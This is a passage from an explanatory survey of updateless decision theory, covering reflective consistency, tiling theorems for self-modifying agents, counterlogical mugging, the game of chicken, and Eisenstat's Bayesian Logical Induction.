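The main argument for mixed-upside updatelessness is still reflective consistency. A participant in the same discussion argued that an AI would not keep a reflectively inconsistent decision theory for long, so studying such theories would be a waste of time. Demski replied that reflective consistency and logical uncertainty may turn out to be incompatible, in which case we may have to find some other way to get what we wanted from reflective consistency.

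But an agent that wants to become a different kind of agent isn't always inconsistent. It might want to change because somebody threatens it, which shows no fault in its reasoning. Under a test Demski suggested, an agent is inconsistent if it regrets choices that follow from foreseeable changes in its beliefs during normal operation. The test is fair if Omega copies the agent and shows the copy evidence that the agent itself might have seen, but not if Omega gives the copy a completely different prior. By this standard, an agent need not prepare for an Omega that rewrites its traders' calculations.

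He then considered whether the agent might still bargain with its altered copy. The agent can pay $10 in a world that the copy considers real, and the copy can secure $1 million in a world that the agent considers real. Each controls something the other wants, as in a prisoner's dilemma, so they might both agree to pay. But if the agent thinks from the start that Omega will almost certainly ask for the $10 and hardly ever pay out, the bargain is bad and the agent should refuse.

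Demski and colleagues proved simple theorems about when updateless agents want to remain updateless. They say that a set of properties "tiles" if an agent with those properties does not want to change them in its later selves. Their first theorem covers an agent that chooses its whole policy at once, under an assumption they call policy fairness, which is that rewards depend only on what the agent does, not on how it decides. Any policy that involves self-modification then has the same value as one that produces the same behaviour without it, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. The Omega that pays inductor A and not inductor B violates policy fairness.

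Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because everything happens in a single calculation and no self has to trust another. They prefer results in which the earlier self can't predict what the later one will do and has to trust it on more general grounds. They turn to the first version of updateless decision theory for this, which chooses one response at a time.

That version can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent chooses between a red and a green button on each of two attempts. Its memory is erased in between, but it knows which attempt it is on. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is an 80% chance that its other self will press red, the expected payoff is 0.8 × $5 = $4 for red and 0.2 × $10 = $2 for green, so it presses red.

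Their theorem for this version rules out such failures by assumption and limits each modification to a single response. The most demanding assumption is that the agent estimates the value of its later choice at least as highly as it would if it knew which option would be best. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. An agent that is still learning mathematics generally doesn't know this, so the theorem doesn't cover an agent that relies on a logical inductor.

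The fairness assumption is also open to dispute. In the discussion of *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, one participant argued that a later decision may be correlated with different things than an earlier one. A person who programs an AI to take some action probably decides the way other people do. If a superintelligence makes the same decision a thousand years later with a computer the size of Jupiter, it probably decides the way other superintelligences do, so the programmer has a reason not to leave the decision to it. Demski replied that any such theorem needs assumptions, and that this case depends on how a policy is computed, not on the policy itself. The participant accepted that the assumption would remove the counterexample but would not rely on it in practice.

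Some philosophers reject the demand. Under "sophisticated choice", an agent predicts what it will later do and plans around it. It foresees that it will refuse Omega, so it never makes a plan that it fails to carry out, which is enough for dynamic consistency as philosophers usually define it. Wei Dai answered that the agent would still change its decision theory before the toss if it could, so it does not endorse its own way of deciding. Since both sides agree about what the agent does, their disagreement is about whether wanting to be a different agent is a defect.

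### Choosing what to ignore

Even if an updateless policy is coherent, it may be no better than the prior behind it. Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* argues that updatelessness only moves the difficulty to the choice of prior. An agent whose action depends on a piece of information can respond better to its circumstances, but other agents may exploit that dependence. No rule independent of the agent's beliefs can determine when the benefit outweighs the risk.

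The game of chicken shows what can go wrong. Suppose that each of two agents can commit to being aggressive. An aggressive agent wins $10 if the other yields, both lose $100 if neither yields, and an agent that yields gets nothing. If an agent thinks that the other will commit with a probability of c, committing is worth

10(1 − c) − 100c = 10 − 110c dollars,

which is positive if c is below 1/11. Two agents that both put c at 5 per cent each expect to gain $4.50, so both commit and both lose $100. Each has followed the best policy by its own prior.

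Eliezer Yudkowsky objected to describing an updateless agent as afraid to learn. For such an agent, learning just means responding to information as its past self would have wanted, so it never needs to remain ignorant. Soto accepted this and restated the problem. The agent must still use its prior to decide in advance which actions should depend on which information, and agents with different priors may decide differently and fail to coordinate. Yudkowsky's argument removes any reason to avoid calculating a digit, but it doesn't determine what the two agents in the game of chicken should believe about each other.

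Soto doubts that sufficiently intelligent agents would find a way to coordinate, because the task gets harder as the agents become more capable. Improving a Go program makes it easier for the program to beat a human, but not to beat a copy of itself. Similarly, more capable agents can find better ways to cooperate, but also cleverer ways to take a larger share.

Other replies treat updatelessness as a kind of bargaining. Suppose one agent knows that the hundredth digit of pi is odd, an imaginary one "knows" that it is even, and a third doesn't know. The first has no direct reason to care about the second. But the third has to take both seriously, so if the first cares about an agreement with the third, it has an indirect reason to consider the second too. On this view, agents don't need to find a single policy for every situation, because they can make many smaller agreements with those they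 have reason to deal with.

The terms of such an agreement needn't follow a fixed probability. A participant in the discussion of *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* pointed out that a self that would give up $100 once so that another could have $10,000 might not agree to do so any number of times. Paying $100 every day for fifty years after losing one coin toss would cost $1,825,000. Another participant was happy to accept even that, since winning the toss would bring a hundred times as much.

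A much simpler way to decide what to ignore is to update on all calculations and remain updateless only about observations. A participant in the discussion of *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* proposed this, arguing that it never discourages clear thinking and still allows cooperation in the more common problems that involve predictors. The agent would refuse to pay in every counterlogical mugging, but such cases may be rare, and if it expected one, it could build another agent that would pay.

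Soto, following the philosopher W. V. Quine, doubted that there is a sharp line between calculation and observation. For example, an agent can learn the same digit of pi by reading it on a web page or by working it out. The reply was that a designer can still draw a line by specifying which inputs reach the agent from outside. Soto also warned that other agents might keep exploiting their own early ignorance of mathematics, which could put an agent that gave this up at a disadvantage. His critic asked for a realistic case of bargaining in which logical updatelessness helps, and the exchange ended without one. On this evidence, the simpler rule seems a reasonable choice for a designer who is willing to accept losses in occasional mugging problems.

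### Learning without giving up the prior

A bad mathematical prior has worse consequences for an updateless agent than for an ordinary one. Two ordinary agents with different but reasonable priors usually come to agree as evidence accumulates. An updateless agent keeps evaluating its policy by the original prior, so an early mistake about mathematics may lead it to follow a foolish strategy forever. The agent could instead choose its commitments by evidential decision theory, using everything it knows at the time, but it might then start making commitments as soon as it existed, when it knew almost nothing. It would be safer if the agent had to do a lot of mathematics before it saw any reason to make a commitment.

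An updateless agent can still learn in many cases. One reader of *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* imagined two envelopes, one containing $100 and the other leading to a loss of $10,000. A long calculation reveals which is which. If an updateless agent has time, it does the calculation and opens the one with $100; otherwise it opens neither.

Demski answered with hypotheses he calls "nosy neighbors". Suppose an AI doesn't know whether rainbows or puppies are valuable and considers the two equally likely. It can find out which world it is in. In a rainbow world, filling the universe with rainbows is worth 100, and in a puppy world, filling it with puppies is worth 90. The other choice is worth nothing in each case. Under a nosy hypothesis, what the AI would have made in the other world also has value.

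| Policy | Each hypothesis values only its own world | Each values both worlds equally |
|---|---|---|
| make what suits the actual world | 95 | 95 |
| always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| make the opposite of what suits it | 0 | 95 |

With ordinary hypotheses, the agent observes which world it is in and makes what is valuable there, but with nosy ones it makes rainbows whatever it observes. Nosy hypotheses are hard to exclude in mathematics because a utility function that counts rainbows in arbitrary computations will also count those in a computation that models the other world.

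The same problem arises with strange beliefs, such as belief in a world whose inhabitants reward agents for ignoring their updateless policy elsewhere. A reader pointed out that as many worlds may punish this, so their effects could cancel out. Demski conceded that he had overstated his case, but he still expected that in many cases a broad prior would let imaginary alternatives outweigh what the agent knows about its own situation.

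He proposes that, for every day n, there must be a time after which all the agent's decisions match those an updateless agent would make with the beliefs of day n. The original prior must therefore eventually lead to the same actions as the later ones. This condition restricts which priors are acceptable but doesn't provide a way to find one.

Open-minded updatelessness is a broader name for attempts to allow some changes to the prior without fully updating on evidence. The 2023 post *Open-minded updatelessness* lets an agent specify a new prior when it thinks of possibilities it had never considered. Other agents might exploit this by choosing what to bring to its attention. The post shows that in decision problems of this kind, an agent can't in general both follow the policy that is best in advance and be safe from exploitation. LessWrong's *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, an overview that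 Demski last edited in May 2026, still describes ordinary updateless decision theory as a method that "in some senses, does not learn".

### Treating new prices as observations

Demski and colleagues call a logical inductor's early beliefs a "terrible" prior. They also describe Bayesian Logical Induction, an unpublished construction by Eisenstat that treats each new list of the agent's prices as an observation. This lets an updateless agent choose a policy for responding to those lists, even if it only thinks and so makes no observations in the usual sense.

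It starts from a logical inductor whose prices obey the rules for "and", "or" and "not" every day. It leaves the prices of the sentences that traders deal in almost unchanged, apart from some rounding. It then sets prices for much longer sentences, including those that write out an entire future price list. If Q is a possible list for tomorrow and Q[φ] is the price it gives to φ, today's prices must satisfy

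P(φ) = Σ P(tomorrow's list is Q) · Q[φ].

For example, if φ costs 50 cents today, tomorrow's price might be 95 cents or 5 cents with equal probability, since these average to 50 cents. When tomorrow's list arrives, the agent conditions on it, so the change in price is an ordinary update.

This lets the agent have a policy for each list of prices. Let φ be the favourable parity in a mugging with stakes of $100 and $10. If φ is priced at 5 cents, the later self values paying at −$4.50 and would refuse. But today's self can adopt the policy of paying whichever list arrives, which is worth $45 by today's prices. It doesn't have to describe an arithmetic in which the digit is different. The list that never arrives is just as impossible as the wrong digit, since the market is a program with only one output. But the agent has to be uncertain about its own future prices anyway, and the construction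 lets it use that uncertainty.

The equation is not enough. An agent can satisfy it by being certain that tomorrow's prices will equal today's, but it would then have assigned zero probability to every change that actually occurs. Demski and colleagues regard this as a sign that the construction needs further conditions. One candidate, from Soto, is that an agent that believes a general statement should also believe its instances, even those too long for any trader to have mentioned. Demski and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that some combination of such conditions would let an updateless agent reason sensibly about its own later beliefs.
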